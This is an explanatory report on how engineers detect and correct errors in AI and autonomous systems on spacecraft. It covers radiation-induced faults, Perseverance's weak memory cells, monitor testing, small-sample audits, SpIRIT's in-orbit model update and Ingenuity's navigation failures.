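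Every sign of the computer's health was normal. The program still gave an answer every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the system log contained no related error, and the power readings were in their usual range. The computer had also passed a memory test, but the test ran before the block and covered only 0.5% of the memory.

One possible cause is a corrupted constant in the last layer that raised the score for "bird" whatever the image showed, though the records are not enough to confirm this. If so, the model's confidence scores for its wrong answers may have been close to 100%. An input monitor would have missed the fault because the images had not changed. A person might notice 39 "bird" labels in a row, but 39 "safe" ratings in a row from a terrain model could be correct if the ground is flat.

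The beam test produced only two such episodes and seven interruptions that stopped the program, so it gives just a rough idea of how common they are. Memon and colleagues also list results from an earlier neutron test of a larger classifier. Of its 5,985 runs, 89 crashed, 46 gave the wrong class, and 2,886 gave different scores but the same class.

In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) measured about one silent error per 17 rad of radiation in Google's Trillium AI chip. They expect a well-shielded satellite in low orbit to receive about 150 rad a year. Each chip would then make about nine silent errors a year, or one in roughly 3 million answers if it gave one answer per second. They think this rate is probably acceptable for running models, but say its effect on training needs more study.

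Larger computers will have more errors. Engadget's *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs* describes a computer with 72 GPUs that NVIDIA says will be ready to launch into orbit in 2027. If the GPUs were as sensitive as Google's chip and had no further protection, together they would make nearly two silent errors a day.

Dunkel, Swope and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models on Myriad and Snapdragon Processors for Space Applications* (2023), ran the same models on the ground and on the International Space Station and found no difference in their outputs. Memory checks also found no errors. The processors had no special protection against radiation, but they were exposed to less of it because the station shielded them and its orbit avoids the polar regions, where radiation is stronger.

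### Protecting the stored model

A *checksum* is a short number that software calculates from a file. Engineers can record the checksum of the weights before departure, and the system can recalculate it later. If even one bit of the file has changed, the two will almost certainly differ. The calculation takes little computation because the processor reads each weight only once. But a checksum can't repair the file or detect a fault in the model's calculations, and it covers only the copy that the software reads. If the software checks a file in storage and then loads it into working memory, that check won't detect a bit that later flips in working memory.

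*Error-correcting memory* stores extra bits with the data, typically eight for every 64. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit in each group and detects two, but it may miss three or more. It works continuously and uses about an eighth more memory and some extra power. Bacellar and colleagues note that small devices often lack the energy and chip space for the strongest versions.

Error-correcting memory can't protect a calculation. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) explains that if a particle disturbs the circuits that multiply and add, the memory receives a wrong sum and stores it as if it were correct. In Google's test, most of the errors came from the chip's logic and on-chip memory, and outputs could be wrong even when no memory error was flagged.

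Correcting data as the processor reads it may leave the flipped bit in memory. A second flip in the same group of bits would then make the data uncorrectable. Engineers can prevent this by *scrubbing*, which means regularly reading through the memory and writing the corrected data back. Scrubbing takes some time and power even when there are no errors.

The system can also reload the weights from a protected copy, which removes any flips in the working copy without having to find them. But reloading interrupts the model, and it can't undo past mistakes, repair broken memory cells, or clear faults elsewhere in the computer. In the beam test, each block ended with a reload of the model and the accelerator's logic, but not the operating system. The block after the 39 birds failed to start, so the reload may not have cleared the fault. Memon and colleagues recommend reloading the model first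 and taking stronger measures only if the fault returns. Rebooting or switching the power off and on resets more of the computer but takes longer.

### Checking the calculation

Running a calculation twice and comparing the results can catch a temporary fault at any step. This takes twice the time and energy, or twice the hardware if two processors work at once. Permanent damage to a processor can cause the same error in both runs, but is unlikely to affect a second processor in the same way. With three runs, the system can use the majority result and keep running.

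*Algorithm-based fault tolerance* checks the arithmetic without repeating all of it. Suppose a layer has two inputs, 5 and 2, and two outputs. The first output uses weights of 2 and 1, which gives 2 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 12. The second uses weights of 3 and 4, which gives 23. The outputs add up to 35. The software also adds the weights for each input, which gives 5 for both, and calculates 5 × 5 + 5 × 2, which is also 35. If a fault turned the second output into 27, the outputs would add up to 39 and the mismatch would reveal the error.

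For a layer with 1,000 outputs, this check adds the equivalent of calculating one more output. It covers only this kind of arithmetic, and it can miss errors that cancel out or are too small to distinguish from rounding. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory reported in a 2022 poster that the method used about 75% less energy than running three copies of a network on a phone processor. Running a single unchecked copy should save only about 67%, so some of the saving must come from something other than running fewer copies, such as not having to compare the three.

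A *known-answer test* runs a stored input through the model and compares the output with a stored correct one. It can reveal permanent damage that repeating a calculation would miss because both runs would be affected in the same way. If a rover ran one test after every ten images, a detectable lasting fault would affect at most ten images before the test caught it. The tests would add 10% to the computing time and energy. They would miss a fault that appeared and disappeared between two tests.

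The choice of test also matters. Memon and colleagues suggest known-answer tests for faults like the one they saw, but did not try them. A test using a picture of a dog would have exposed that fault, but one using a picture of a bird would have missed it. Checking the model's scores is also more sensitive than checking only the class it chooses. In the neutron test, a check on the scores could have caught 2,932 faulty runs, compared with 46 for a check on the class alone.

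*Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (Peltekis, Nicopoulos and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) describes known-answer tests for an AI chip's arithmetic circuits. Each time the chip loads a new group of weights, it multiplies them by four simple sets of inputs and compares the results with stored values. If every input is 1, the result should be the sum of the weights. In simulations, the tests detected about 94% of permanent faults. They added 0.5% to 2% to the running time and 3% to the chip's area. Most of the missed faults were in parts of the multipliers that the loaded weights didn't use, so they would probably not have affected the calculation that followed. The tests can't catch a temporary fault that occurs during that calculation, but algorithm-based fault tolerance can.

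Each method misses some faults, so *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends combining them: error correction and scrubbing for memory, repeated runs for critical calculations, and plausibility checks on outputs.

### Perseverance's weak memory cells

Perseverance can now work out its own position by matching camera images to a map made from orbit, using a phone processor that originally relayed data to the Ingenuity helicopter. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), this processor is more than 100 times faster than the rover's main computers. But it was not built to withstand radiation, and its working memory has no error correction. *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team made it reliable enough to use.

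The team originally planned to calculate the position twice, with a reboot in between to clear the memory, and to accept the result only if the two output files had the same checksum. They first tried this in *shadow mode*, in which the rover calculated a position but did not use it. In December 2024, the test stopped because an image failed its checksum after the main computer sent it to the processor. In January 2025, the two runs gave positions 1 mm apart. The difference was harmless, but the checksums didn't match, so the software rejected the result.

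The team at first suspected that stray particles had flipped bits, but errors kept appearing in later runs. In June 2025, they ran a program that filled 1 GB of memory with known patterns and read them back after delays of up to 30 seconds. It found 15 faulty addresses, many of which failed repeatedly. Two later tests found 20 and 27 weak bits. Memory cells of this type slowly leak charge, and the hardware usually refreshes them every 64 milliseconds. Long exposure to radiation can make a cell leak so fast that it loses its charge before the next refresh. This fits the first test, in which every faulty bit was stuck at 0.

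The team then wrote a program that reserves the damaged *pages* (small blocks of memory) so that no other program can use them. In an August 2025 trial, it reserved 29 pages, and three memory tests afterwards found no errors. Two other attempts failed when the rover marked the processor as faulty. After the team made changes, including reserving less memory at once, the program succeeded in all three later attempts.

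New weak cells kept appearing, so the team also relaxed the comparison between the two runs. Most of the memory holds pixel values, and one wrong pixel typically moves the calculated position by less than 1 cm. The rover's main computer now accepts two results if their positions and uncertainties agree to within 10 cm. If a run produces no result, the processor tries again.

The rover first used the complete system in regular operations on 2 February 2026. The first attempt failed because an image had the wrong checksum. The next two gave identical positions, and the rover corrected its estimated position by 1.27 metres. On 16 February, the first two runs gave identical results. According to JPL, the software takes about two minutes to find the position. Sending the data to the processor takes about half an hour, during which the rover can do other work.

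These two successes are good evidence that the workaround functions, but too few to show how often it will fail. Both runs use the same images and map, so an error in the map could lead both to the same wrong position. The 10 cm tolerance works because a small memory error usually causes only a small change in position. A terrain model would need a different rule, because a small change in a score near the threshold can change "unsafe" to "safe".

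### Checking the sensors

An intact model can still fail if its camera is damaged. Engineers can give a rover a *calibration target*, a panel with patches of known colour and brightness, and have the camera photograph it regularly. If the ground looks smoother in recent images, this helps engineers tell whether the terrain has changed or the lens is blurred, because a blurred lens would also blur the edges of the patches.

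If all the target's patches look 20% darker, the cause may be a less sensitive camera, weaker sunlight or dust on the target. A *reference lamp* inside the instrument removes the dependence on sunlight. Lamps fade with use, so engineers can fit two and use one only rarely. If the images look darker under the regular lamp but not under the spare, the regular lamp has probably faded. A lamp behind the lens can't reveal dust on the front of the lens, so the instrument may still need the outside target. These checks use little computing, but they take time away from other observations, and the lamps use power.

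A rover could also run its model on a picture of the target, which would test the camera, processor and model together. The light will differ each time, so engineers would have to allow a range of outputs instead of requiring an exact match.

If all these checks pass, the operator has good evidence that the system is still the one engineers tested. An alarm from an input monitor is then more likely to come from a change in the surroundings than from a change in the machine. But the checks can't show that the model suits those surroundings. On Summerland Trail, a terrain model trained on firmer ground could have passed them all and still rated the slope as easy to climb.

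## What can tests before departure and late checks add?

Before departure, engineers have labelled data and can measure how often a monitor catches the model's mistakes. After departure, the system may still make contact occasionally, and engineers can then check some of its past outputs. Both kinds of evidence predate the system's current decision, so their value depends on how much has changed since.

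### Testing the monitor

Engineers need labels to count how often a monitor misses the model's mistakes or raises false alarms. They also need enough mistakes to test the monitor on. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a test with 5,000 images will include only about five mistakes. Engineers can cause more by injecting faults, for example by blurring images, freezing a sensor reading, shifting a timestamp or flipping bits in the model's weights.

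Suppose engineers test a terrain model's monitor on 1,000 images in each of three conditions and get these results.

| Condition | Model's mistakes | Mistakes missed | Right answers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon light | 20 | 4 (20%) | 980 | 10 (1%) |
| Low sun | 60 | 45 (75%) | 940 | 30 (3%) |
| Dust on the lens (injected) | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 700 (88%) |
| All | 280 | 59 (21%) | 2,720 | 740 (27%) |

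The totals are a poor guide to how the monitor performs in any one of the three conditions. Low sun would matter most for a rover driving in winter, and there the monitor missed three-quarters of the mistakes. With dust on the lens, it caught almost every mistake, but only by rejecting 89% of the images. The totals also depend on how many images of each condition the engineers included.

The choice of test images also matters. Suppose engineers have 10,000 images from ten sites and set aside a random tenth for testing. Most test images will be nearly identical to one taken seconds earlier or later that was used to set the monitor's threshold, so the test measures how well the monitor works at familiar sites. To learn how it might do at a new site, engineers can set the threshold using nine sites, test on the tenth, and repeat this, leaving out a different site each time.

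Tests at ten sites provide only ten examples for judging whether the monitor will work at a new site, even if they include 10,000 data points. If the monitor would fail at 26% of similar sites, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.74¹⁰) of working at all ten. A perfect record therefore can't rule out failure at a quarter of similar sites, and the mission may reach a site unlike those tested.

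A monitor that works on injected faults may not work on real ones. Engineers can inject only the faults they have thought of, and they often apply them suddenly and at a fixed strength, whereas dust builds up over months. If they use those faults to tune the monitor, it may rely on a quirk of the simulation, such as the even grey of computer-generated fog. Even similar faults can give very different results, as the two kinds of blur did in the runway experiment. Amoukou and colleagues' method missed a much larger share of harmful shifts in real census data than in artificial tests.

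Injected faults also usually leave the right answer unchanged. A blurred picture of firm sand still shows firm sand, so blurring can't test for concept shift. To test for that, engineers need real cases in which the same appearance went with a different answer, such as the drives on Summerland Trail. The impossibility result means that a monitor without labels can't be relied on to catch such cases, but the test would at least record which ones the monitor misses.

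### Running in shadow

Shadow mode avoids some of these problems because the system processes live data on its real hardware while something else makes the decisions. Perseverance's team found the weak memory cells this way.

AstroForge, a company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to test its control system, Solo, in shadow mode on DeepSpace-2, a spacecraft it is sending to a near-Earth asteroid. Solo will then control another spacecraft, Autonomy-1, which is supposed to complete its whole mission without a command from the ground after separating from its rocket. Wall (2026) describes the plan in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*.

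By early December 2026, neither spacecraft had launched. According to Wall, DeepSpace-2 will share a rocket with IM-3, a Moon lander from Intuitive Machines. NASA's *Moon Base* page lists IM-3 for early 2027, and Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive expects a launch in March or April. AstroForge's website labels DeepSpace-2 as a 2027 launch, although in late September the text below that label still gave the fourth quarter of 2026. If DeepSpace-2 launches in April and Autonomy-1 follows before the end of the year, engineers will have at most about eight months of shadow results, perhaps none of them from the asteroid itself.

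Those results can show whether Solo runs reliably on a flight computer and keeps up with real sensor readings. Engineers can also compare Solo's choices with the commands DeepSpace-2 actually follows. But where the two differ, they face the selective-labels problem again, because nobody will see what would have happened if the spacecraft had followed Solo.

Shadow mode also hides errors that compound, because the system's decisions don't affect what it sees next. Suppose a rover's steering software turns one degree too far left every 10 metres. In shadow mode, other software keeps the rover on its route, so the steering software starts each step from the right place and would end it only 17 cm off. If it were in control, the errors would add up. After 100 metres the rover would be almost 10 metres off its route, facing ground that never appeared in the shadow test.

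Engineers can search for such mistakes in a simulator, where the software's decisions change the images it receives, but those images are simulated. They can also hand over control gradually, starting with short manoeuvres that leave time for a correction. AstroForge plans to go from giving Solo no control on one spacecraft to full control on the next. Unless it adds steps in between, Autonomy-1 will be the first flight on which Solo's decisions affect the situations it must handle.

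### Reading the record afterwards

Once a system is in control, engineers can check its record of its actions whenever it makes contact. Castano and colleagues developed a method for this and tried it on simulated flybys of Neptune and Triton. Their software reconstructs the spacecraft's actions from its event messages and sensor data, then compares them with many simulated runs. The same actions may happen at different times in two normal runs, so the software uses *dynamic time warping*, which stretches or compresses one sequence to line it up with another. A score near 1 means the actual run closely resembles a simulated one, and a low score suggests something went wrong.

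The comparison works only if the simulations cover the ways a normal mission could unfold. In the trial, the "actual" run was one of the simulations, so the trial did not test that assumption.

The record can also look normal when the result is useless. Castano and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft that takes three pictures while vibrating. It completes every step without an error, but the pictures are blurred. Somebody has to look at the outputs to learn whether they were any good.

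### How many outputs are enough?

Suppose an operator picks 300 of a terrain model's past outputs at random, an expert finds the correct answer for each, and the model was right every time. If the model's error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%,

and at higher error rates it would be smaller. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 1%. With 60 outputs and no errors, the limit is about 5%, because 0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6%. In general, n outputs without an error give a limit of about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

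A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. To support a limit of 1% while allowing for one error, the operator would have to check 473 outputs. The operator also has to choose the number of outputs in advance, because anyone who keeps checking until they find 300 correct outputs in a row will eventually succeed, even with a poor model. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, this takes about 1,900 outputs on average.

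This calculation requires the images to be selected at random, and because the randomness comes from the selection, successive images don't need to be independent, as they do for the input tests. A spacecraft that deletes most of its images must choose which ones to keep before it knows how many it will take, but it can still select them at random by using *reservoir sampling*. To keep 60 images, the software stores the first 60. It then stores the k-th image with probability 60/k, deleting one of the 60 at random to make room. At any moment, every image taken so far has had the same chance of still being in storage.

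### Random outputs or doubtful ones?

Checking random outputs can seem wasteful when most of them are easy. Suppose a rover has classified 10,000 patches, 1,000 with low confidence and 9,000 with high confidence. If 200 of the low-confidence answers and 90 of the high-confidence answers were wrong, the overall error rate is 2.9%.

A random sample of 100 answers would contain about three errors, while 100 low-confidence answers would contain about 20. The low-confidence sample gives engineers more mistakes to study, but its 20% error rate is far above the overall rate of about 3%. The sample also leaves out all 90 confident errors, which the rover has no way to flag.

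The operator could instead check 50 answers from each group and weight the results by group size. If 10 of the low-confidence answers and none of the high-confidence answers were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0% = 2%. Even with no errors in 50 answers, the high-confidence group could have an error rate of up to about 6%, so the overall rate could be several times higher than the estimate.

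Careful selection is more useful for retraining. *Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-Based Aerospace Applications* (Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) tested it on a model that estimates a satellite's position and orientation from images. The selection algorithm took the model's uncertainty into account and chose a varied set of informative inputs. Retraining on labels for half of the inputs worked about as well as using labels for all of them, but half would still be far too many for most remote spacecraft.

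### How a result ages

An audit covers only the period it sampled and gives an average over that period. If 300 checked outputs come evenly from 300 days, about 30 come from the last month. If all 30 are right, they limit that month's error rate, on their own, only to about 10%. If the rover reached new ground three days before the end, about three of the checked outputs come from there, and three right answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 63%. The audit puts no limit on the error rate after the last sampled output unless the operator assumes something about how fast conditions can change.

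An operator who can label 300 outputs a year might check 25 a month. If the error rate jumped to 20%, that month's sample would almost certainly (99.6%) contain an error. If it rose to only 2%, the chance would be 40%. Small regular samples can reveal a collapse within a month, plus the time needed to send and label the data, but a slight decline could go unnoticed for much longer. The operator can also save some labels for the days after an input alarm, when the last audit is most likely to be out of date. Regular samples are still necessary because concept shift would not trigger that alarm.

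### SpIRIT's ten labels

Even 60 outputs can be too many for a small spacecraft to send to Earth for checking. SpIRIT, described in *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite* by Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues, could send about 1 MB a day, shared among all its instruments. A full image took 6 to 7 MB and a thumbnail about 0.5 MB, so 60 thumbnails would have used the entire daily allowance for a month, and 300 for five months.

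SpIRIT carried a model that sorted images of the Earth into cloudy and clear. Engineers had trained it on 76,800 image tiles from another satellite, Sentinel-2, but it did badly in orbit. Its AUROC was 0.555, barely better than guessing. (The paper gives this as the result for all 128 usable images, though the accompanying rates match a set of 98.)

The team corrected the model without bringing the images down or sending new weights up:

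1. *Run.* The satellite ran the model on the 128 images and sent down only its scores, with the time and place of each image. The per-run limit of 20 images meant that this took seven runs over several weeks.
2. *Label.* Software on the ground looked up the cloud cover at 36 points around each location in a reconstruction of past weather. If the average was above 20%, it labelled the image cloudy. Where cover varied too much from point to point, a person looked at a thumbnail instead. The weather data supplied 101 labels and people supplied 27.
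3. *Select.* The team chose the ten images on which the model and the weather data disagreed most, and sent those ten labels up.
4. *Update.* The satellite retrained only the last layer of the model, passing through the ten images five times.
5. *Audit.* It ran the updated model on 20 other images, and the team compared the old and new answers for the same images.

The second column of the table shows results for the original model with recalibrated scores and a new threshold. The last column adds a comparison that the team did not make, with a rule that always answers "cloudy".

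| | Original | Original, recalibrated | Updated | Always "cloudy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (of 20) | 2 | 8 | 19 | 17 |
| Cloudy images recognised (of 17) | 1 | 7 | 17 | 17 |
| Clear images recognised (of 3) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.284 | 0.284 | 0.794 | 0.5 |
| F1 score | 0.100 | 0.538 | 0.971 | 0.919 |

The update raised the AUROC by 0.510 and the F1 score by 0.871. These gains are large, but recalibration alone could have produced half of the F1 gain. The updated model's advantage over always answering "cloudy" comes from two clear images. When Joukhadar and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 20 images, the updated model's AUROC ranged from 0.412 to 1.000 and the original's from 0 to 0.765, so the ranges overlap. They describe these ranges as a check on stability within the 20 images, not as the uncertainty for new ones.

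The 20 images were also unusually hard for the original model, whose AUROC on them was about half its overall AUROC. The gain might have been smaller on a more typical set. Of the 20 audit labels, 16 came from the same weather data as most of the labels in the mission. If those data were wrong about some kind of place, the model could learn the mistake and the audit could count it as correct.

It is also unclear why the update worked. All ten training images were labeled clear, which would normally make a model classify more images as clear. Instead, the updated model classified 18 of the 20 images as cloudy, up from three. Joukhadar and colleagues don't explain this.

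The team had planned to audit the updated model on all 118 remaining images and then make further updates, but the satellite developed faults and they lost reliable access to its computer after the first 20. The flight showed that an operator can change a model in orbit by sending up ten labels, but judging whether a change improved the model requires a larger audit than the team could complete. The method also needs an independent source of answers on Earth, such as weather records for clouds. No such record could show whether a patch of Martian sand is firm.

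### Learning where the model fails

A small labelled sample can also make a model's stated uncertainty more reliable without changing the model. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*. They randomly split labelled cases from the new conditions into two parts and use the first to train a second model, the *audit model*, to estimate how likely the original is to be right about each input. This resembles Amoukou and colleagues' error predictor, except that the audit model learns from mistakes made in the new conditions.

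Suppose the original terrain model answers "safe" and the audit model estimates that this answer has a 30% chance of being right. With only two classes, the method turns this into a 30% probability of safe and a 70% probability of unsafe. It then uses the second part of the labelled cases to set the minimum probability an answer needs to be on the list it gives the rover. The list might be "safe", "unsafe" or both, and the rover could avoid any patch whose list includes "unsafe".

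If the threshold is set for 90%, the list contains the right answer at least 90% of the time on average, even if the audit model is poor. The guarantee holds under any drift between the original training data and the new sample, including concept shift, but only if later inputs come from the same conditions as that sample. Stricter guarantees need more labeled cases. For 99%, the second part must contain at least 99 cases, or the method has to list every possible answer every time.

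Zhou and colleagues point out that a model could average 90% by being right about the 90% of cases it has memorised and wrong about all the others. They designed a second version that sets separate requirements for inputs the audit model considers reliable and unreliable. How well this protects the difficult cases depends on how accurately the audit model identifies them, which depends on the few labels it learned from.

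### Deciding whether to change the model

Operators may also have to choose between the deployed model and an updated version. This can take far fewer labels than measuring either one's accuracy. Suppose two versions of a terrain model give different answers for 40 of 1,000 images. On the other 960, they are both right or both wrong, so those images can't affect the choice. If there are only two classes, exactly one version is right about each of the 40. Once the new version has been right about 21 of them, it is the more accurate of the two on these 1,000 images, and the operator can stop labeling. The operator still won't know whether either version is good enough to use.

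In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this idea in a system called PORTAL. PORTAL selects labels that could change the choice, and stops when the remaining labels can't change it or the possible gain is too small to justify another label. They tested it mainly on models that adapt to each new batch of images, for example by recalculating the averages the network uses to normalise its internal values.

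One test applied a model trained on photographs to photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. When the images arrived grouped by class, the adapted version was right 22.6% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged model. PORTAL switched between versions from batch to batch and reached 51.3%, so its main benefit was preventing a harmful update.

In another test on the same collection, always using an alternative version of the model lowered accuracy by 5.8 points. Using three labels per batch to choose between the two versions raised accuracy by 2.3 points over the original. When the labelled images were excluded from the score, the gain was 1.8 points with targeted labels and 0.9 with random ones. So targeted labels can be better for choosing between models, even though they give a misleading estimate of overall accuracy.

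The benefit is smaller when one version is clearly better. On small photographs with artificial corruptions, PORTAL used about 610 labels to reach 79.3% accuracy, while a simpler selection method needed about 7,070 for almost the same result. Always using the best adapted version gave 79.7% without any labels, but an operator would have to know in advance which version was best.

Targeted labels can also lead to the wrong choice if they favour one version. Let Δ be the better version's true advantage, b the bias that the selection adds, m the number of labels and σ the standard deviation of the difference on a single label. Zhang and colleagues model the probability of choosing the worse version as

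Φ(−√m (Δ + b) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose the new version is better by 2 points, σ is 30 points, and the labels come mostly from shadowed slopes, where the new version does worse.

| Labels | Wrong choice, no bias | Wrong choice, bias of −5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37% | 69% |
| 400 | 9% | 98% |

More labels make the operator more likely to choose correctly when there is no bias, but more certain of the wrong choice when a bias is large enough to make the worse option look better.

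PORTAL limits this problem by grouping images according to the versions' answers and weighting each group by how common it is. It assumes that, within a group, the labelled images have the same mix of right answers as the rest. Its experiments also provided labels as soon as the system requested them. A spacecraft's labels might arrive weeks later, so the version chosen with them would be used on images taken in newer conditions. Zhang and colleagues use periodic label checks to detect when old comparisons no longer hold. On a remote mission, the labels for those checks would have to come from the same small label budget.

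## How have spacecraft fared when they had to check themselves?

SpIRIT's operators had weeks to gather labels for its cloud detector. A spacecraft that is landing, or a helicopter in flight, may have only seconds to check whether its measurements are sound. Engineers later worked out what had happened in a few such cases, and their accounts show which signals the software had and how it used them.

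In all these cases, engineers wrote the equations and rules that the onboard systems used to turn sensor readings into a position, a speed or a schedule, instead of training a model on examples.

### A lost picture on Ingenuity's sixth flight

Ingenuity, the small helicopter that Perseverance carried to Mars, had to estimate its own position, velocity and tilt in flight. Its software did this by adding up measurements of acceleration and rotation over time from an *inertial measurement unit* (IMU). Small errors add up too, so the software corrected the estimate using a camera that photographed the ground 30 times a second. The software used each picture's recorded time to predict where rocks and ripples from earlier pictures should appear. The gap between their predicted and actual positions in the picture was the proxy signal, and the software treated any gap as an error in its motion estimate.

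About 54 seconds into the flight on 22 May 2021, one picture was missing, and every later picture arrived with the wrong time. In NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, the helicopter's chief pilot, Håvard Grip, explains that the software then kept correcting errors that did not exist, which made the helicopter swing back and forth, at times tilting by more than 20 degrees. Even a timing error of one frame, a thirtieth of a second, matters in flight, because a helicopter moving at 4 metres per second travels 13 cm in that time.

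Ingenuity still landed within about 5 metres of its target. Its designers had built the control system to stay stable despite large errors, including timing errors. They had also programmed it to ignore the camera during the last part of the descent, because they wanted smooth estimates close to the ground, and the swinging stopped once the software was no longer using the pictures.

The engineers learned the cause from the flight data the helicopter sent back. Software might have detected it more simply during the flight by looking for a gap between pictures. At 30 pictures a second, a missing picture leaves a gap of known length, and finding it requires no information about the terrain.

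### Too few features on flight 72

On Ingenuity's last flight, in January 2024, the navigation system received its pictures, but they showed too few features to track because the helicopter was over an area of steep sand ripples. The designers had built the system for flat, pebbly ground and a test programme of up to five flights.

The number of features the software could track was a useful proxy signal, and it had already been indicating trouble. According to SpaceNews, team lead Travis Brown said the system was "starting to struggle" on flight 70 but was still within the experience of past flights. On flight 71, the same trouble triggered an emergency landing. The helicopter landed moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times what its designers had allowed for, but it did not appear to be damaged. The team then planned a short vertical hop to find out where the helicopter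 was.

On 18 January 2024, Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, the software could no longer find enough features. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting. The team regained contact the next day, and pictures that reached Earth six days after the flight showed severe damage to the rotor blades.

JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives the scenario that investigators consider most likely. Poor velocity estimates led to a hard landing with a high sideways speed. Hitting the slope of a ripple made the helicopter pitch and roll, which overloaded the spinning blades and snapped all four about a third of the way from the tip. The team rejected its initial suspicion that the blades had hit the ground. Grip said that fatigue or unseen damage from flight 71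 could also have contributed, in which case the blades may have broken just before the landing.

The warning on flight 72 was correct but came too late to help. The helicopter was already descending, and without the camera it had to rely on the IMU, whose errors grow quickly. The warnings on flights 70 and 71 came earlier, when the team could still decide whether to fly again. Comparing flight 70 with past flights may have made its warning look less serious, since those flights had also gone far beyond the original plan. An input monitor that updates its reference with each new batch of data has the same weakness.

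### How Perseverance finds its position

Perseverance's visual odometry also accumulates errors, and its software continually estimates how large they might be. *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover* (Verma, Nash and colleagues, 2024) describes a drive of 655.8 metres over three Martian days, during which the uncertainty grew from zero to 32.92 metres. JPL says the uncertainty can reach 35 metres.

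Too much uncertainty about a rover's position can end its drive. Planners mark permitted and forbidden zones on a map, and as the uncertainty grows, the rover's software shrinks the permitted zones and enlarges the forbidden ones. If the rover could be 33 metres from its estimated position in any direction, a permitted corridor 60 metres wide would disappear. The rover then stops and waits for instructions, even if it is in the middle of the corridor. Mapping experts on Earth find its true position by matching its pictures to an orbital map, which can take a day or more.

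The system that now lets the rover do this matching itself is called Mars Global Localization. Nash, Dwight and colleagues (2024), in *Censible*, explain the method:

1. *Photograph.* The rover finds its orientation, for example from the position of the Sun, and takes stereo pictures all around it, usually five pairs.
2. *Project.* The software turns the pictures into a view from above, made of squares 25 cm wide to match the orbital map.
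3. *Simplify.* For each square, it records which of the eight neighbouring squares are darker. It does the same for the map. This makes the comparison less sensitive to lighting, which is rarely the same in both.
4. *Match.* It slides the view across the map and counts the differences at each position, including differences in the height of the ground. The position with the lowest total is the estimate.

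Searching 30 metres in each direction means comparing 57,600 positions. One of them always has the lowest total, even if the true position is not among them, so the software needs ways to reject false matches. One way is to measure how sharply the total rises around the best position. Among long, similar ripples, for instance, many positions along a ripple might fit almost equally well, so the total would hardly rise in that direction.

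Nash and colleagues describe the checks in the version now on Mars. A match must meet thresholds on two measures of confidence, and the software rejects any correction larger than a set limit. It also verifies the starting position for the search. Two separate runs must agree, mainly because of the weak memory cells described earlier. The result replaces the rover's position estimate only if it passes every check.

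The team tested the matching on all 264 suitable panoramas from the first two and a half years of the mission. Independent experts had already located each one by hand. The table compares the method's results with those of two older image-matching methods and with results under less favourable settings.

| Method | Average error | Errors above 5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Perseverance's method | 0.36 m | 0 of 264 |
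| Same, with one stereo pair | 0.88 m | 6 of 264 |
| Same, searching 150 m in each direction | 0.92 m | 1 of 264 |
| Mutual information | 24.33 m | 216 of 264 |
| Normalised cross-correlation | 24.97 m | 225 of 264 |

The largest error with the normal settings was 1.07 metres. The experts' position estimates are accurate only to about half a metre, so they may account for part of the measured error. JPL gives the system's accuracy as about 25 cm, which was the most common error in this test rather than the maximum.

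There were no large errors in 264 stops, so the rate at similar stops is probably below about 1.1%. That limit might not hold on new terrain. The team also compared settings on the same panoramas, which could make the results look slightly better than they would on new ones.

The software first ran on Mars in September 2023, in shadow mode and on stored pictures. On 2 February 2026, after an autonomous drive of 159 metres, it corrected the rover's position by 1.27 metres. The rover's stated uncertainty was 8.4 metres, so the odometry was much more accurate on that drive than its stated uncertainty suggested. The match reduced the uncertainty to 1.5 metres. Two weeks later, after a 36-metre drive, the correction was 0.35 metres.

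The February 2 location was "relatively featureless", according to JPL's *Mars Global Localization Pinpoints Perseverance's Location*. Ground like that probably ended Ingenuity's mission, but the rover had the advantages of standing still, seeing up to 40 metres in every direction, and being able to compare heights as well as brightness. Experts on Earth can also check its position estimate by matching the same panorama by hand.

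By 11 October 2026, the rover had driven 45.22 km, farther than any other vehicle on another world. In *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026), the mission's chief engineer for robotic operations describes the rover's ability to locate itself as a way to drive farther without human help.

### A schedule that corrects itself

Perseverance also runs an *onboard planner*, which schedules its activities. Before the planner took over on 5 October 2023, the rover started activities at times set by the team on Earth. The team had to allow plenty of extra time for each activity, because one that ran late could force the rover to cancel the next. If an activity finished early, the rover often sat idle.

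The planner estimates when each activity can run, using current conditions on the rover and how long earlier activities actually took. If the team allows 60 minutes for an observation and it ends after 40, the planner can start the next activity 20 minutes sooner. NASA calls the software AI, but it follows programmed rules and places the most important activities first.

This is a much easier problem than navigating over sand. The planner has to predict how long an observation will take, but the actual duration is known as soon as the observation ends. Checking the prediction therefore requires no proxy signal, and an error in one estimate doesn't have to affect the next.

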